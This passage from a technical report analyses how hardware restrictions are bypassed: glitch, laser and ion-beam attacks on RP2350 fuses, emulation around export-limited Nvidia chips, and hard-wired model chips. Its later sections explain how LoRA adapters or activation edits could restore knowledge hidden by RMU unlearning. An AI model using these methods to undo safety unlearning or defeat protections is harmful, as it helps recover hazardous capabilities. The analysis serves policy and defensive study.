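| Kévin Courdesses | Made the signature check examine the wrong data | Laser and a chip with its back exposed |
| Hextree | Disturbed two instructions, which left the secret unlocked | Electromagnetic pulse equipment |
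| IOActive | Read the antifuses directly | Focused ion beam |

Cullen's attack is the closest to restoring a disabled function. When the RP2350 starts, a circuit reads the security settings from the antifuses. To detect interference with the power, it also reads a known test value stored nearby and checks that it is correct. But if the memory loses power, it can keep returning the last value read from it. Cullen cut the power just after a test read, so the circuit received the test value again instead of the real settings. Interpreted as settings, the test value happened to turn on the chip's second type of processor core and allow debugging, which gives an outsider control of the processor. If the test value had stood for the most restrictive settings, the attack might have left Cullen with a locked chip.

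Muench and Hextree both found gaps in the voltage detectors. The slides for *Security through Transparency* explain that Raspberry Pi had calibrated the detectors for the chip's normal clock speed, but the code that Muench attacked runs on a slower clock. The detectors also sense only certain places on the chip, so they can miss an electromagnetic pulse aimed elsewhere. Hextree found that even at their highest sensitivity, the detectors missed enough ordinary voltage disturbances to make an attack feasible.

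A separate experiment, *Glitching the Raspberry Pico with a Raspberry Pico*, succeeded in 2.5% of attempts, and its write-up estimates that reading the memory takes about 50 attempts. At that rate, 50 attempts give a 72% chance of at least one success. A low success rate is therefore little protection if a script can run the attempts unattended. Developing an attack takes much longer. Muench described his as a several-month project with many dead ends.

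Raspberry Pi said afterwards that it had overestimated how well its detectors worked, how hard it was to inject several faults in a row, and how much a laser attack would cost. Courdesses had built his own laser system on a limited budget.

### Reading antifuses with an ion beam

The IOActive team, Zonenberg and colleagues, read the chip's antifuses by taking the chip apart rather than by disturbing its operation. Some fuses are easy to read this way. An ordinary optical microscope shows whether a laser has cut a metal link, and an electron microscope shows the damage in most electrically blown fuses. But programming a modern antifuse makes a hole in an insulator only about a nanometre thick, and the hole is too small for a scanning electron microscope to show. Manufacturers had claimed that these antifuses were virtually impossible to read.

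Zonenberg and colleagues detected the hole by its electrical effect instead of imaging it. They dissolved the chip's packaging in nitric acid and polished the chip down to the first layer of wiring above the memory. They removed the rest of that layer with a focused ion beam, then scanned the exposed contacts with the beam at low power. The beam's positive charge partly switches on the transistors in the memory. Contacts look bright in programmed cells, where the charge drains away through the hole in the insulator, and dark in blank cells, where the charge builds up.

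One scan covers many cells, so once the chip was polished, the team could image a block of 4,096 bits in about an hour. They had first needed two test chips and about three days to work out where each bit was stored. They published the resulting map, so nobody attacking this chip has to repeat that work.

Their method can't yet distinguish between two neighbouring cells that share a contact, so it shows only whether at least one of them is programmed. This is enough to recover the whole key if the key sits in one half of a memory page and the other half is blank. Raspberry Pi suggests storing the opposite value in the neighbouring cell, which makes every pair look the same. Zonenberg and colleagues think further work could probably defeat this countermeasure too.

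An ion-beam instrument costs several hundred thousand dollars, plus tens of thousands a year to run. A university laboratory may rent one out for about $200 an hour, or roughly twice that with an operator. Three hours with an operator would cost about $1,200, not counting the day of preparation.

This attack destroys the chip, and reading a bit doesn't restore anything by itself. The attack would be useless against a memory limit like the one on the CMP 170HX, because the limit was never secret. It also doesn't defeat the RP2350's secure boot, because the antifuses hold only a fingerprint of the key that verifies the maker's signatures, and nobody can use that fingerprint to sign new software. The attack is most useful when many chips share a secret, so Zonenberg and colleagues recommend giving every device its own key.

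An attacker can also sometimes learn a key without damaging the chip, by measuring the power the chip draws while it uses the key. Raspberry Pi set a second challenge to test encryption software it had designed to resist such measurements. *Side-Channel Analysis of the RP2350 Challenge 2* (2026) reports a successful attack on an ordinary RP2350 board.

### Attacking the revised RP2350

Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge* announced a revised chip, called A4, about a year after the original went on sale. heise's *Raspberry Pi has revised the RP2350 microcontroller* reports that the revision corrected most of the weaknesses through a metal spin, which changes the chip's wiring layers but not its transistors. The challenge slides list fixes for all four fault attacks, in either the A4 or an intermediate version called A3, but none for the ion-beam attack. The new version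 does not fix chips already in use, and by the time of the announcement Raspberry Pi had sold more than half a million of its own boards with the RP2350.

In *Shoot on (Core)Sight*, Plin (2026) used a laser to turn the A4's disabled debugging connection back on. The antifuses hold eight copies of the flag that disables debugging, and the flag takes effect if at least three copies are set. If all eight are set, an attacker would have to corrupt at least six of them. Plin instead attacked a single register that can override the flag while the chip is running and has no such redundancy.

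He first had to find the register on the chip. He ran a program that repeatedly switched chosen bits of the register on and off, and photographed the faint infrared light that transistors give off when they switch. By comparing images taken while different bits were switching, he narrowed the search to three small regions. Each of his five comparisons took about 11 hours of exposures. He then scanned part of one region, about 0.006% of the chip's logic area, with a laser and found two spots 1.7 micrometres apart where a pulse turned on the bits he wanted.

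Once he knew where to aim the laser, Plin could restore debugging in as little as five seconds, and it stayed on until a full reset. He still couldn't read the chip's secret, because the normal software locks the secret's memory page at startup. So he used a rescue mode that halts the chip before that software runs, then fired the laser again and read the secret.

Plin's setup cost about $250,000, and he tested only one chip. He found the two spots on that chip by running his own software on it before he locked it. An attacker with a locked chip would first have to find the spots on an unlocked one. They should be in the same places on both chips, since the factory makes them from the same masks, but Plin didn't test how well the laser settings carry over from one chip to another.

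Turning bits off was much easier than turning them on. Pulses cleared the register's bits across an area of 53 by 25 micrometres, though Plin used different pulse settings for that scan. Chip designers may be able to use this by ensuring that the easiest errors to cause leave the chip more restricted. Plin's own recommendation is to add redundancy to the register as well as to the antifuses.

### Writing and unwriting bits

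A chip that can program its own fuses already contains the circuits for blowing them, so an attacker can change the fuses without touching them with a probe, by getting the chip to accept a programming command it should reject. Kate changed the fuses on the CMP 170HX this way. With this method, writing a fuse bit was only somewhat harder than skipping a check, though much riskier.

Reversing a blown fuse is far harder. The chip has no circuit for it, so the attacker would have to move the displaced metal compound back into place, or repair an insulator a nanometre thick, without damaging anything nearby. None of the attacks on the Tegra X2 or the RP2350 reversed a blown fuse. An attacker with the necessary equipment would probably find it easier to change the wiring around the fuse.

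While testing ways to remove material from a chip with a beam of argon ions, Zonenberg and colleagues accidentally programmed every antifuse in the memory array to 1. They had already opened the chip, so this was not a practical attack. It suggests that changing bits in bulk may be easier than changing one chosen bit, at least in the direction that programming allows. Under Kate's rule that blowing a fuse must never add functions, such an accident could only restrict the chip further.

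### Editing circuits at 5 nanometres and below

A focused ion beam can also rewire a chip by cutting wires and depositing metal to make new ones. If a fuse controls a circuit through a single wire, an attacker could in principle cut that wire and connect the circuit to a permanent "on" signal. This works only if the circuit is already on the chip, because an ion beam can join a few wires but can't practically add the huge number of transistors in a missing bank of multipliers or high-speed link.

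The RP2350 is made with a 40-nanometre process, while recent AI chips use processes that manufacturers call 5-nanometre or smaller. People who work on restrictions for AI chips disagree about whether ion-beam editing would also work on these chips. Doubters point out that the transistors are now three-dimensional and sit under more than a dozen layers of wiring. The beam also damages the material around its target, which matters more when parts are smaller and closer together.

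Others reply that "5 nanometre" is a marketing name, not a measurement. On such chips, neighbouring wires or transistor gates are typically about 25 to 50 nanometres apart. *Defense-in-Depth* (2019) reports that one commercial instrument can remove circuitry with a precision of 5 nanometres. It adds that the ratio of a hole's depth to its width also matters, because a narrow hole is less likely to damage other wires on the way down. An attacker can avoid most of the wiring by working from the back of the chip, although manufacturers are starting to put power lines there.

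An edited AI chip has to run at full speed for months, whereas IOActive's chip only had to hold its data long enough for one scan, so the instrument's precision doesn't settle the dispute. The attacks on the Tegra X2 and the RP2350 are of little help in settling it, because none of them involved editing the wiring of a working chip.

A state may be able to afford to edit chips one by one, though Ansari calls this economically implausible. If each edit took an hour at $400, including the operator, editing 10,000 chips worth $20,000 each would cost $4 million in beam time, or 2% of the chips' value. Ten instruments running day and night could finish in six weeks. If preparing each chip also took a working day, as it did for IOActive, that would add about 40 person-years of labour, which a state could also afford.

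The success rate matters much more than the cost of the beam time. If half the edits ruined the chip, the losses would come to $100 million, 25 times as much. A designer can lower the success rate by repeating the same check in many places, so that an attacker has to edit all of them. If each edit succeeds 95% of the time and a chip needs 20 of them, about 36% of the chips would survive.

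## Working without the missing function on export chips and low-precision chips

An owner can also compute the same result as the missing function in a different way, without tampering with the chip using voltage faults, lasers or ion beams. niconiconi did this on the mining card by replacing one throttled instruction with two that ran at full speed. This is usually slower than using the missing function would be. Stronger fuses or better signature checks can't prevent it, because the owner uses only functions that the maker left on.

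### Slower links on the A800 and H800

After the US government restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022, Nvidia offered Chinese customers the A800. It was an A100 whose NVLink connections to other chips ran at 400 GB per second instead of 600, The Express Tribune reported. A spokesperson said the hardware kept the chip within the rules and that it "cannot be programmed to exceed" the limit, according to AI Business' *Nvidia Offers Slower AI Chip to China Amid US Export Ban*. The H800 was a similarly limited H100, with NVLink cut from 900 to 400 GB per second and slower double-precision arithmetic.

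Nvidia's claim may well be true, but it concerns only the speed of a link. How much the slower link hinders training depends on how the customer arranges the work. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has described its arrangement in detail. It trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. The training took 2.788 million chip-hours according to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), or about 57 days on the whole cluster.

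V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of which are used for each token. The experts are on different chips, so the data for each token must travel to its experts and back in almost every layer. Each server has eight chips, connected by NVLink, which achieves about 160 GB per second in each direction. Between servers, data travels over a network called InfiniBand at 50 GB per second for each chip. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the ratio of computation to communication at about 1:1, so a chip that alternated between computing and communicating would spend about half its time waiting for data.

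DeepSeek's main remedy was a schedule called DualPipe, which splits the work into pieces so that a chip calculates on one piece while it sends and receives data for another. If calculation takes time *C* and communication takes time *M*, then

time without overlap = *C* + *M*

time with full overlap = max(*C*, *M*)

When *C* and *M* are equal, overlapping them halves the total. DualPipe uses extra memory because it keeps two copies of the model's parameters, though *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* notes that later work found a way to avoid this.

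DeepSeek also reduced the data sent between chips. Each token uses eight specialized experts, which could be in eight different servers, but V3 may choose experts from at most four servers. A token crosses InfiniBand once for each server, and NVLink then passes it to the chips that hold its experts. Sending tokens to their experts as 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones halved that part of the traffic. During training, DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism, a common technique that splits every matrix across several chips and needs very fast links between them.

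### What the slower links cost DeepSeek

Each chip used 20 of its 132 multiprocessors (15%) to move data, which left the tensor cores in those 20 almost idle. Freeing all 20 for calculation would have given the chip at most 18% more arithmetic capacity (132 ÷ 112 = 1.18). An H100 would also have needed some multiprocessors to move data, so the export limit accounts for only part of that loss.

The export chip's slower NVLink may explain little of how V3 routes tokens to experts. By DeepSeek's figures, NVLink at its reduced speed could deliver each token to an average of 3.2 experts per server without delay. V3 needs only two per server when it spreads eight experts over four servers. The bottleneck for this traffic was InfiniBand, which the export version of the chip had not slowed. The cut to NVLink had a larger effect in forcing DeepSeek to avoid some methods and spend engineering time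 on alternatives.

Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, report that each chip sustained 432 TFLOPS in training, about 44% of its peak for 16-bit arithmetic. Much of the work used 8-bit arithmetic, which has a higher peak, so the chips were further from their limit than 44% suggests. Gaps in the schedule took up about 2 of the 20 seconds in each training step. DeepSeek gives no figures for the same run on H100s, so we can't tell how much of the slowdown came from the export limit and how much from the ordinary inefficiency of a large cluster.

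Designing the schedule and the communication software counts as a fixed cost in the cost formula. DeepSeek has published much of that software, so other H800 owners can avoid part of this cost. Unlike an unlock, a substitute computation also has a running cost, because any remaining slowdown recurs every time the program runs.

The number of chips DeepSeek had may have constrained it more than the links between them did. Zhao and colleagues say their network design could connect 16,384 chips, but policy and regulatory constraints kept the cluster to just over 2,000. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that favours tighter export controls, quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that money was never the company's problem, but bans on advanced chips were.

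### The H20's weak arithmetic

The H20 succeeded the H800 in the Chinese market. New export rules limited processing power, so Nvidia reduced the H20's arithmetic speed and left its links at full speed, the opposite of what it did with the H800. The table combines figures from Tom's Hardware's *The tale of Nvidia's HGX H20* and *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026).

| Function | H100 | H20 | H20 as a share of H100 |
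|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit matrix arithmetic | 990 TFLOPS | 148 TFLOPS | 15% |
| Double-precision arithmetic | 34 TFLOPS | 1 TFLOPS | 3% |
| Memory | 80 GB | 96 GB | 120% |
| Memory speed | 3.35 TB/s | 4.0 TB/s | 119% |
| NVLink | 900 GB/s | 900 GB/s | 100% |

Tom's Hardware gives 495 TFLOPS for the H100's 16-bit arithmetic. That is probably too low, because DeepSeek's utilization figures imply a peak of 988 TFLOPS for the closely related H800.

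How much the cut matters depends on how many operations a program does on each byte it fetches from memory. A standard approximation is

attainable speed = min(peak arithmetic, operations per byte × memory speed)

The two limits are equal at a chip's ridge point. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) calculates this point for 8-bit arithmetic as 74 operations per byte on the H20 and about 590 on the H100. Below 74, memory limits the speed of both chips, and the H20 is slightly faster. Above 590, arithmetic limits both, and the H20 is 6.7 times slower.

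When a language model writes an answer, the chip uses each weight it fetches for one multiplication and one addition per user being served. If each weight takes one byte, serving *b* users at once takes 2*b* operations per byte. By this rough count, the H20 reaches its ridge point at 37 users and the H100 at 295, ignoring the memory that conversations take up. Reading a long prompt takes far more operations per byte than the H20's ridge point.

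The Institute for Progress estimates that the H20 is 20% faster than the H100 at running models, close to its 19% lead in memory speed. That advantage presumably disappears with long prompts or very large groups of users. Programmers have also adapted software to the chip. *FlashMLA-ETAP* (2025) describes a way to rearrange the attention calculation to make better use of the H20's limited arithmetic capacity.

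A limit on arithmetic alone therefore slowed training models much more than running them. The Institute for Progress argues that this distinction matters less now because developers train models partly on text generated by other models and partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task. Both methods require chips that are good at running models.

### Building double precision from small multipliers

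Nvidia cut the H20's double-precision performance even more than its AI performance. Double precision stores a number in 64 bits, enough for about 16 decimal digits, and scientists rely on it to simulate weather, materials and nuclear reactors. AI needs far less precision, so Nvidia has also been giving double precision less room on chips it sells everywhere. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* lists double-precision speeds of 40 TFLOPS for the B200 and 1.39 TFLOPS for the newer B300. Nvidia left most of this function out of the B300's design, so an owner may have little to unlock.

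An owner can still build precise multiplications out of imprecise ones. Suppose a machine can multiply only two-digit numbers and the task is 1234 × 5678. Splitting each number into two-digit parts gives four products:

- 12 × 56 = 672, which counts 10,000 times
- 12 × 78 = 936, which counts 100 times
- 34 × 56 = 1,904, which counts 100 times
- 34 × 78 = 2,652, which counts once

Shifting the four small products and adding them gives 6,720,000 + 93,600 + 190,400 + 2,652 = 7,006,652, the same result as a four-digit multiplier.

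The Ozaki scheme splits each matrix into several matrices of short numbers, called slices, multiplies the slices on the chip's fast low-precision tensor cores, then scales and adds the results. Double precision takes seven or eight slices of 8-bit integers per matrix, so up to 64 matrix multiplications, though a program can skip the ones too small to affect the answer.

A newer version, Ozaki II, uses remainders instead. In the same example, the machine could divide both numbers by 97, 99, 100 and 101 and multiply only the remainders. The product's remainders are 51, 26, 52 and 80, and 7,006,652 is the only number below 97 × 99 × 100 × 101 (about 97 million) with all four of those remainders. This also takes four multiplications, so it saves nothing here, but double precision needs only 15 or 16 integer matrix multiplications, one for each divisor.

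### Measured speed and accuracy

*FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems* (Świrydowicz, Malaya and colleagues, 2026) measured both approaches on a B200 and on a GB300, which contains the B300 chip. The researchers work for AMD, which competes with Nvidia and is preparing a chip with strong double-precision hardware. The table shows TFLOPS for multiplying two square matrices. The emulation used Ozaki II on 8-bit floating-point units, with 12 divisors.

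| Rows in each matrix | GB300, native | GB300, emulated | B200, native |
|---|---|---|---|
| 384 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 5.65 |
| 1,024 | 1.05 | 4.63 | 27.10 |
| 4,096 | 1.10 | 30.82 | 35.18 |
| 8,192 | 1.10 | 50.62 | 35.64 |
| 32,768 | 1.10 | 74.19 | 36.11 |

For the largest matrices, emulation was 67 times as fast as the GB300's own double-precision units and twice as fast as the B200's. It reached 88 TFLOPS with 10 divisors. For the smallest matrices, emulation was slower than the native units. The work of splitting and recombining grows with the number of entries, but the multiplication work grows faster, so splitting and recombining outweigh the time saved on multiplication only when the matrices are small.

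The theoretical ceiling is higher, at 135 TFLOPS on the B300, as calculated by Matsuoka (2026) in *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)*. An 8-bit floating-point number holds fewer exact digits than an 8-bit integer, so each divisor needs about three products, and 12 divisors need 37 in total. Dividing the chip's 5,000 TFLOPS of 8-bit arithmetic by 37 gives the ceiling. Better software may close some of the gap. Lu, Maeder and colleagues (2026) found in *EmuGEMM* that existing programs lost much of their time moving intermediate results to and from memory. Their integer version keeps more of the work on the chip and reaches over 80% of the hardware's peak integer rate. *Ozaki 2.5* (2026) projects that emulation on the GB300 could beat the native units even for matrices with 32 rows, but the projection comes from a model, not a running program.

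In ordinary tests, Świrydowicz and colleagues got results very close to native double precision when they used enough divisors, even for matrices that magnify small errors. The emulated results were identical on all three chips they tried, including one from AMD, while native results differed slightly between chips. The method was less accurate when numbers of very different sizes appeared together. The researchers multiplied the columns of one matrix by random powers of two and divided the matching rows of the other by the same powers, which should leave the product unchanged. Native arithmetic handled this correctly, but emulation lost accuracy as the range widened, and its results were visibly wrong once the powers ranged from about 2⁻³⁴ to 2³⁴. *Guaranteed DGEMM Accuracy While Using Reduced Precision Tensor Cores* (2025) extends the scheme to address this problem by choosing the precision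 to suit the data.

Emulation also uses a lot of memory. Multiplying two matrices with 40,960 rows takes 37.5 GB in native double precision and 100 to 120 GB with the integer version of Ozaki II.

Researchers disagree about how much scientific computing can use emulation. Świrydowicz and colleagues found that large matrix multiplications dominated only one of 11 applications and benchmarks, and estimate that emulation suits less than 10% of scientific computing. Matsuoka, who directs a Japanese supercomputing centre, argues that most other common calculations can also be rewritten as 8-bit matrix operations. His exceptions include three-dimensional Fourier transforms, which current hardware would run well below the speed its memory allows. His case rests mostly on modelling, so measurements so far support emulation for little beyond large matrix multiplications.

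The B300 also shows why blocking a substitute is difficult. Besides double precision, Nvidia cut the chip's 8-bit integer arithmetic, from 4,500 to 319 trillion operations per second. Integer emulation of double precision, which reached 127 TFLOPS on the B200 with 16 divisors, reached only 9 on the GB300. But programmers could use the 8-bit floating-point units, which Nvidia needs to keep fast for AI. *DGEMM with Ozaki Scheme I/II on FP4 Tensor Cores* (2026) describes a version for 4-bit units, and *DGEMM without FP64 Arithmetic* (2025) shows how to emulate double precision on a chip with no double-precision units. Nvidia added emulation to its standard mathematics library in October 2025, so many users won't have to write the code themselves.

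### When a slowdown removes a capability

A programmable chip with enough memory can carry out any computation that another chip can, given enough time. Removing one of its arithmetic functions therefore imposes a slowdown, and removes a capability only if the slowdown makes the work impractical. If a fraction *f* of a program's running time depended on the missing function, and the substitute takes *k* times as long, then

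new time ÷ old time = (1 − *f*) + *f*·*k*

With *k* = 30, a program that spent 5% of its running time on the function takes about 2.5 times as long, and one that spent all its running time on it takes 30 times as long.

Even *k* is often smaller than the cut in peak speed. Matsuoka gives the example of a simulation that updates each point on a grid from its neighbours and does half an operation per byte. The B200 and the B300 both have memory that delivers 8 TB per second, which limits this program to 4 TFLOPS. The B300's native units limit it further, to about 1.3 TFLOPS. Without any emulation, the program would therefore run on the B300 at about a third of its speed on the B200, although Nvidia cut the peak to roughly a thirtieth.

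Whether a slowdown is tolerable depends on the user's deadline and budget. If DeepSeek had trained V3 on 2,048 H20s and arithmetic had been the only limit, training would have taken just over a year instead of 57 days. Finishing in 57 days would have required about 13,700 H20s, which would cost $165 million to $190 million at the $12,000 to $14,000 each that Tom's Hardware reports. This assumes that the larger cluster would be equally efficient, which is optimistic. A university laboratory could not afford this, but 13,700 chips is only about 2% of the 700,000 that Chinese companies had reportedly ordered.

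### Why memory and links are harder to replace

An owner can make up for slow arithmetic by doing more arithmetic of another kind, but no arithmetic can add memory to hold a model's weights. Weights that don't fit on the chip have to be read from elsewhere, and the speed of that connection then limits the speed of the model. At one byte per parameter, generating each token for a single user requires reading 37 GB of V3's weights. Memory as fast as the H20's delivers that in about 9 milliseconds. The mining card's link to its host computer, at 0.85 GB per second, would take about 44 seconds.

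Some data doesn't need to stay in memory because the chip can recalculate it. DeepSeek did this with certain intermediate results during training. But the weights are the product of the entire training run, so the chip can't recalculate them as needed. Compressing them saves memory, but too much compression makes the model's answers worse.

Links have a similar minimum, since each chip needs results that only another chip has. Arranging the work better can reduce the traffic, and communicating during the calculation can hide it, but only while the calculation takes at least as long as the communication. DeepSeek's ratio of calculation to communication was already near 1:1. If its slowest link, InfiniBand, had been half as fast and it had found no further savings, communication time (*M*) would have been twice calculation time (*C*), and training would have taken about twice as long.

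The effect is larger when a user is waiting for an answer. Zhao and colleagues calculate that InfiniBand would limit V3 to 67 tokens per second for each user, even if calculation took no extra time. With links of 900 GB per second in each direction between all the chips, they calculate a limit of about 1,200. Both figures are theoretical, and most of the difference between them comes from the links.

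People can also change the model so that it needs less memory or communication. V3 stores about 70 KB of data for each token of a conversation, compared with 516 KB for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, so a conversation of 100,000 tokens takes up 7 GB instead of 52 GB. Zhao and colleagues report that a server costing about $10,000, with a consumer graphics card, can run the whole model at nearly 20 tokens per second because V3 uses so few of its parameters at a time. No consumer card can hold all 671 billion parameters, so most of them must stay in the server's ordinary memory, and a limit on the graphics card's memory alone would not have prevented the server from running V3.

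## Models whose weights are built into the chip or locked to it

The chips described so far load a model's weights from memory as data, so an owner can always replace them with retrained weights, even if the maker has disabled some of the chip's functions. A hard-wired model's weights can't be replaced because they are part of the chip's circuit layout. Hard-wiring is the only way for hardware to make a model's knowledge permanent, and it does so only for the copy on that chip.

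### Weights laid down as circuits

Taalas, a Toronto company, presented the HC1 in February 2026, a chip hard-wired with Llama 3.1 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that Meta had released openly. The weights are in mask ROM, memory whose contents the factory sets through its photomasks, and the chip does the multiplications in the same place. The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026) quotes Ljubisa Bajic, the company's chief executive, as saying that a single transistor stores a four-bit weight and performs its multiplication. Taalas keeps the circuit secret, so outsiders can't easily check his claim.

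The main benefit is speed. Taalas reports about 17,000 tokens per second for a single user in its own tests. To match that, a chip that fetched its weights from memory at half a byte each would need 68 TB per second of memory bandwidth, 20 times the H100's. The HC1 rounds its weights to a mix of 3-bit and 6-bit numbers, and Bajic acknowledges in *The path to ubiquitous AI* that this makes the model somewhat worse.

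*Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes another layout in much more detail. The chip is designed for a 4-bit version of GPT-oss 120B, an open model from OpenAI, so each weight can take only 16 values. For each output, the chip has 16 regions, one per value, and each weight is a wire that connects an input to the region for that weight's value. The chip adds up the inputs in each region and multiplies the total once. If inputs of 3, 5 and 2 all have the weight 4, it calculates 4 × (3 + 5 + 2) = 40 instead of three separate products.

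This layout also makes the chips cheaper to manufacture. Liu and colleagues estimate that a straightforward design would need over 200 different sets of photomasks, costing $6 billion. In their design, only the wires in four upper layers differ between chips, so all 16 chips can share 60 of their 70 masks. This lowers the estimated cost of the first build to $184 million.

The table gives figures from Taalas, which calls the HC1 a technology demonstrator, and from Liu and colleagues, who simulated their design but did not manufacture it.

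| | HC1 | Hardwired-Neuron design |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-oss 120B |
| Chips | 1 | 16 |
| Area of each chip | 815 mm² | 827 mm² |
| Speed | 17,000 tokens per second for one user | 250,000 tokens per second in total |
| Power | About 200 W per card | 6.9 kW for the system |
| Changing the weights | New masks for two metal layers, about two months | New masks for four wiring layers, about $44.3 million |
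| Writable parts | Conversation data, adapters, context length | Conversation data, embedding tables |

The two designs fit similar numbers of parameters on a chip (8 billion and 7.5 billion), which makes Liu and colleagues' area estimate more believable. Their claim that their design is 5,555 times as fast as an H100 is less convincing. They give the H100's speed as only 45 tokens per second, but GPT-oss uses just 4 of its 128 experts for each token, so the H100's memory is fast enough for something like 1,000 even with one user. The speed they give for their own design is presumably the total for the 216 conversations it can handle at once, or about 1,160 tokens per second each.

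Taalas did not say what new masks for the HC1 would cost. One of its vice presidents told The Next Platform that training a model costs about 100 times as much as customizing a chip for it in reasonable volumes.

AMD completed its purchase of Taalas on 17 November 2026, according to *AMD-Aktie* (2026). Tech.eu's *AMD acquires AI chip startup Taalas for $2.9B to advance AI inference* (2026) reports a price of about $2.9 billion, though *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas* (2026) says $1.4 billion of this is contingent. AMD plans to use the technology alongside its Instinct AI chips but has not named a product or a date.

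### Retraining through the writable parts

Nobody can fine-tune weights that are built into a chip's wiring. Editing the wiring with an ion beam is impractical, because changing even 0.01% of the HC1's weights would take 800,000 separate edits. An attacker with enough money could order a new chip with retrained weights, but running those weights on ordinary chips would cost far less.

The HC1's support for LoRA adapters reopens a path to retraining. An adapter leaves a weight matrix *W* as it is and adds a correction from two much smaller matrices, *A* and *B*, which the chip keeps in ordinary writable memory:

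output = *W*·*x* + *B*·(*A*·*x*)

A small adapter may be enough to uncover knowledge that unlearning has only hidden. Removing one direction per layer from the activations was enough for Łucki and colleagues to undo RMU. If *r* is a direction of length 1, removing it from a matrix's output gives

*W*·*x* − *r*·(*r*ᵀ·*W*·*x*)

where *r*ᵀ·*W*·*x* measures how much of the output lies along *r*. This is the adapter formula with *B* = −*r* and *A* = *r*ᵀ·*W*. In Llama 3.1 8B, two matrices in each layer write to the stream of activations that the next layer reads. Adapters of this kind on all of them would hold about 850,000 numbers, or 1.7 MB at two bytes each. They wouldn't reproduce the attack exactly, because activations carried over from earlier layers bypass these matrices, and it isn't clear whether the HC1's adapters attach at the right points. But the amount of writable memory is unlikely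 to be the obstacle.

An adapter probably has to be larger to add knowledge the model never had than to restore unlearned knowledge, because it has to store the knowledge itself. The virology module in Roland and colleagues' 800-million-parameter model takes up about 100 MB, though they didn't look for the smallest module that would work. The likely difference in size is a reason to hard-wire a model trained on filtered data, or one without its removable modules, rather than an unlearned one.

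A chipmaker could omit support for adapters or allow only adapters it has signed. The second restriction would depend on the kind of firmware check that Pry bypassed on Nvidia's mining card.

Liu and colleagues list adapters as future work, but their design already keeps the model's embedding tables in separate writable memory. These tables convert each token into the list of 2,880 numbers that the first layer receives. An owner who controls that memory could alter the tables, or search for inputs that match no real token but draw out hidden knowledge.

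Models that need several chips may be open to another attack. Taalas planned to spread larger models over several cards connected by a server's PCIe links, and Liu and colleagues' chips exchange partial results in every layer. These links carry activations or parts of them, so an owner who could intercept and change the data might be able to remove a direction from the activations without altering any weights. This would be harder with Taalas's arrangement, because activations leave a card only between one group of layers and the next.

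### Prompts and other copies

Prompts work the same way on a hard-wired model as on any other copy. An attacker who found optimized text like Łucki and colleagues' could use it on every chip with the same weights. The HC1 would also speed up the search for such text, since one chip could generate almost 1.5 billion tokens of trial answers in a day. Users can also paste facts the model lacks into the prompt.

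Hard-wiring a model's weights into a chip doesn't stop people from changing other copies. Even if no HC1 chip can be altered, anyone can still download Llama 3.1 8B and fine-tune it on an ordinary graphics card.

If a developer keeps its weights secret, each chip it sells is a copy that someone could try to read. Mask ROM stores bits as physical structures, so a laboratory might recover the weights by removing the chip's layers one at a time and imaging them. This could be very expensive, but it would only have to be done once, because the laboratory would then have the weights as a file it could fine-tune and share. Training a new model on the chip's answers would be easier. But if the chip's model has been through unlearning, Lee and colleagues' distillation results suggest that the new model would pick up little of the hidden knowledge, while reading the circuits would recover all of it.

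A hard-wired chip therefore preserves whatever removal the developer did before manufacture, even if it was shallow. If the developer used RMU, the hazardous knowledge stays in the chip, which blocks only attacks that require changing the hard-wired weights. The HC1 is not an example of removal. Bajic says Taalas chose Llama 3.1 8B for the HC1 because it was small and openly available, and the ordinary version of that model scores far above guessing on WMDP's cybersecurity questions. A developer who wanted to freeze an unlearned model would have to test it again after rounding the weights, since rounding could change how well the unlearning holds.

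Neither Taalas's announcement nor Liu and colleagues' paper reports testing whether an unlearned capability can be restored on a hard-wired model. Other researchers may have tested this, but the conclusions here are based on how the circuits work and on attacks against ordinary models.

### Locking a model to authorised chips

A developer can also keep the weights in an ordinary file but lock them so that the model runs properly only on certain hardware. *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues, 2024) proposes several ways to do this, mainly to protect companies from model theft. The paper assumes the attacker has the locked weights and knows the model's architecture but has no authorised chip. It excludes attackers with physical access to authorised hardware, and it says that none of the locks provides security on its own.

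A lock that ties a model to a chip can be soft or hard. A soft lock makes the model slower or less accurate on other chips, while a hard lock reduces it to random guessing on them.

Soft locks exploit differences in what chips do efficiently. Some chips support number formats that others lack, and some can save time by skipping weights that are zero. Clifford and colleagues fine-tune the model to work in one form, such as 32-bit numbers, and fail in another, such as 8-bit numbers, by minimizing

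loss = error in the authorised form + *λ* · (*ε* − error in the unauthorised form)²

The second term pulls the error in the unauthorised form towards a high target, *ε*, set to 5. This is slightly worse than the error of about 4.6 from guessing evenly among 100 categories.

The method worked well on small models. The image classifier ResNet50 scored 78% on a test with 100 categories, but 1% once a quarter of its weights were set to zero. A smaller classifier fell from 90% to 25% on a ten-category test when converted from 32-bit to 8-bit floating-point numbers. The method failed when the authorised and unauthorised forms used two different 8-bit formats. Accuracy dropped to 47% in the authorised format and was only 6 points lower in the other.

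Clifford and colleagues also tried to break the soft locks, in three ways:

- **Retraining.** Where the lock took effect with half the weights set to zero, about five passes through the training data restored most of the accuracy. Locks that took effect with 5% or 25% of the weights set to zero did not recover fully. A 2025 poster by Clifford and colleagues says that retraining takes about as much computation as the original training, which seems too strong for the lock that gave way in five passes.
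- **Noise.** Adding random noise to the weights is much cheaper than retraining. It recovered a lot of accuracy in some cases and hardly any in others.
- **Emulation.** An attacker can run the model in its authorised form on a chip that isn't built for it. In tests with a 2.7-billion-parameter language model, this roughly halved the speed, from 4,692 to 2,468 tokens per second for zero-skipping and from 3,505 to 1,865 for number formats.

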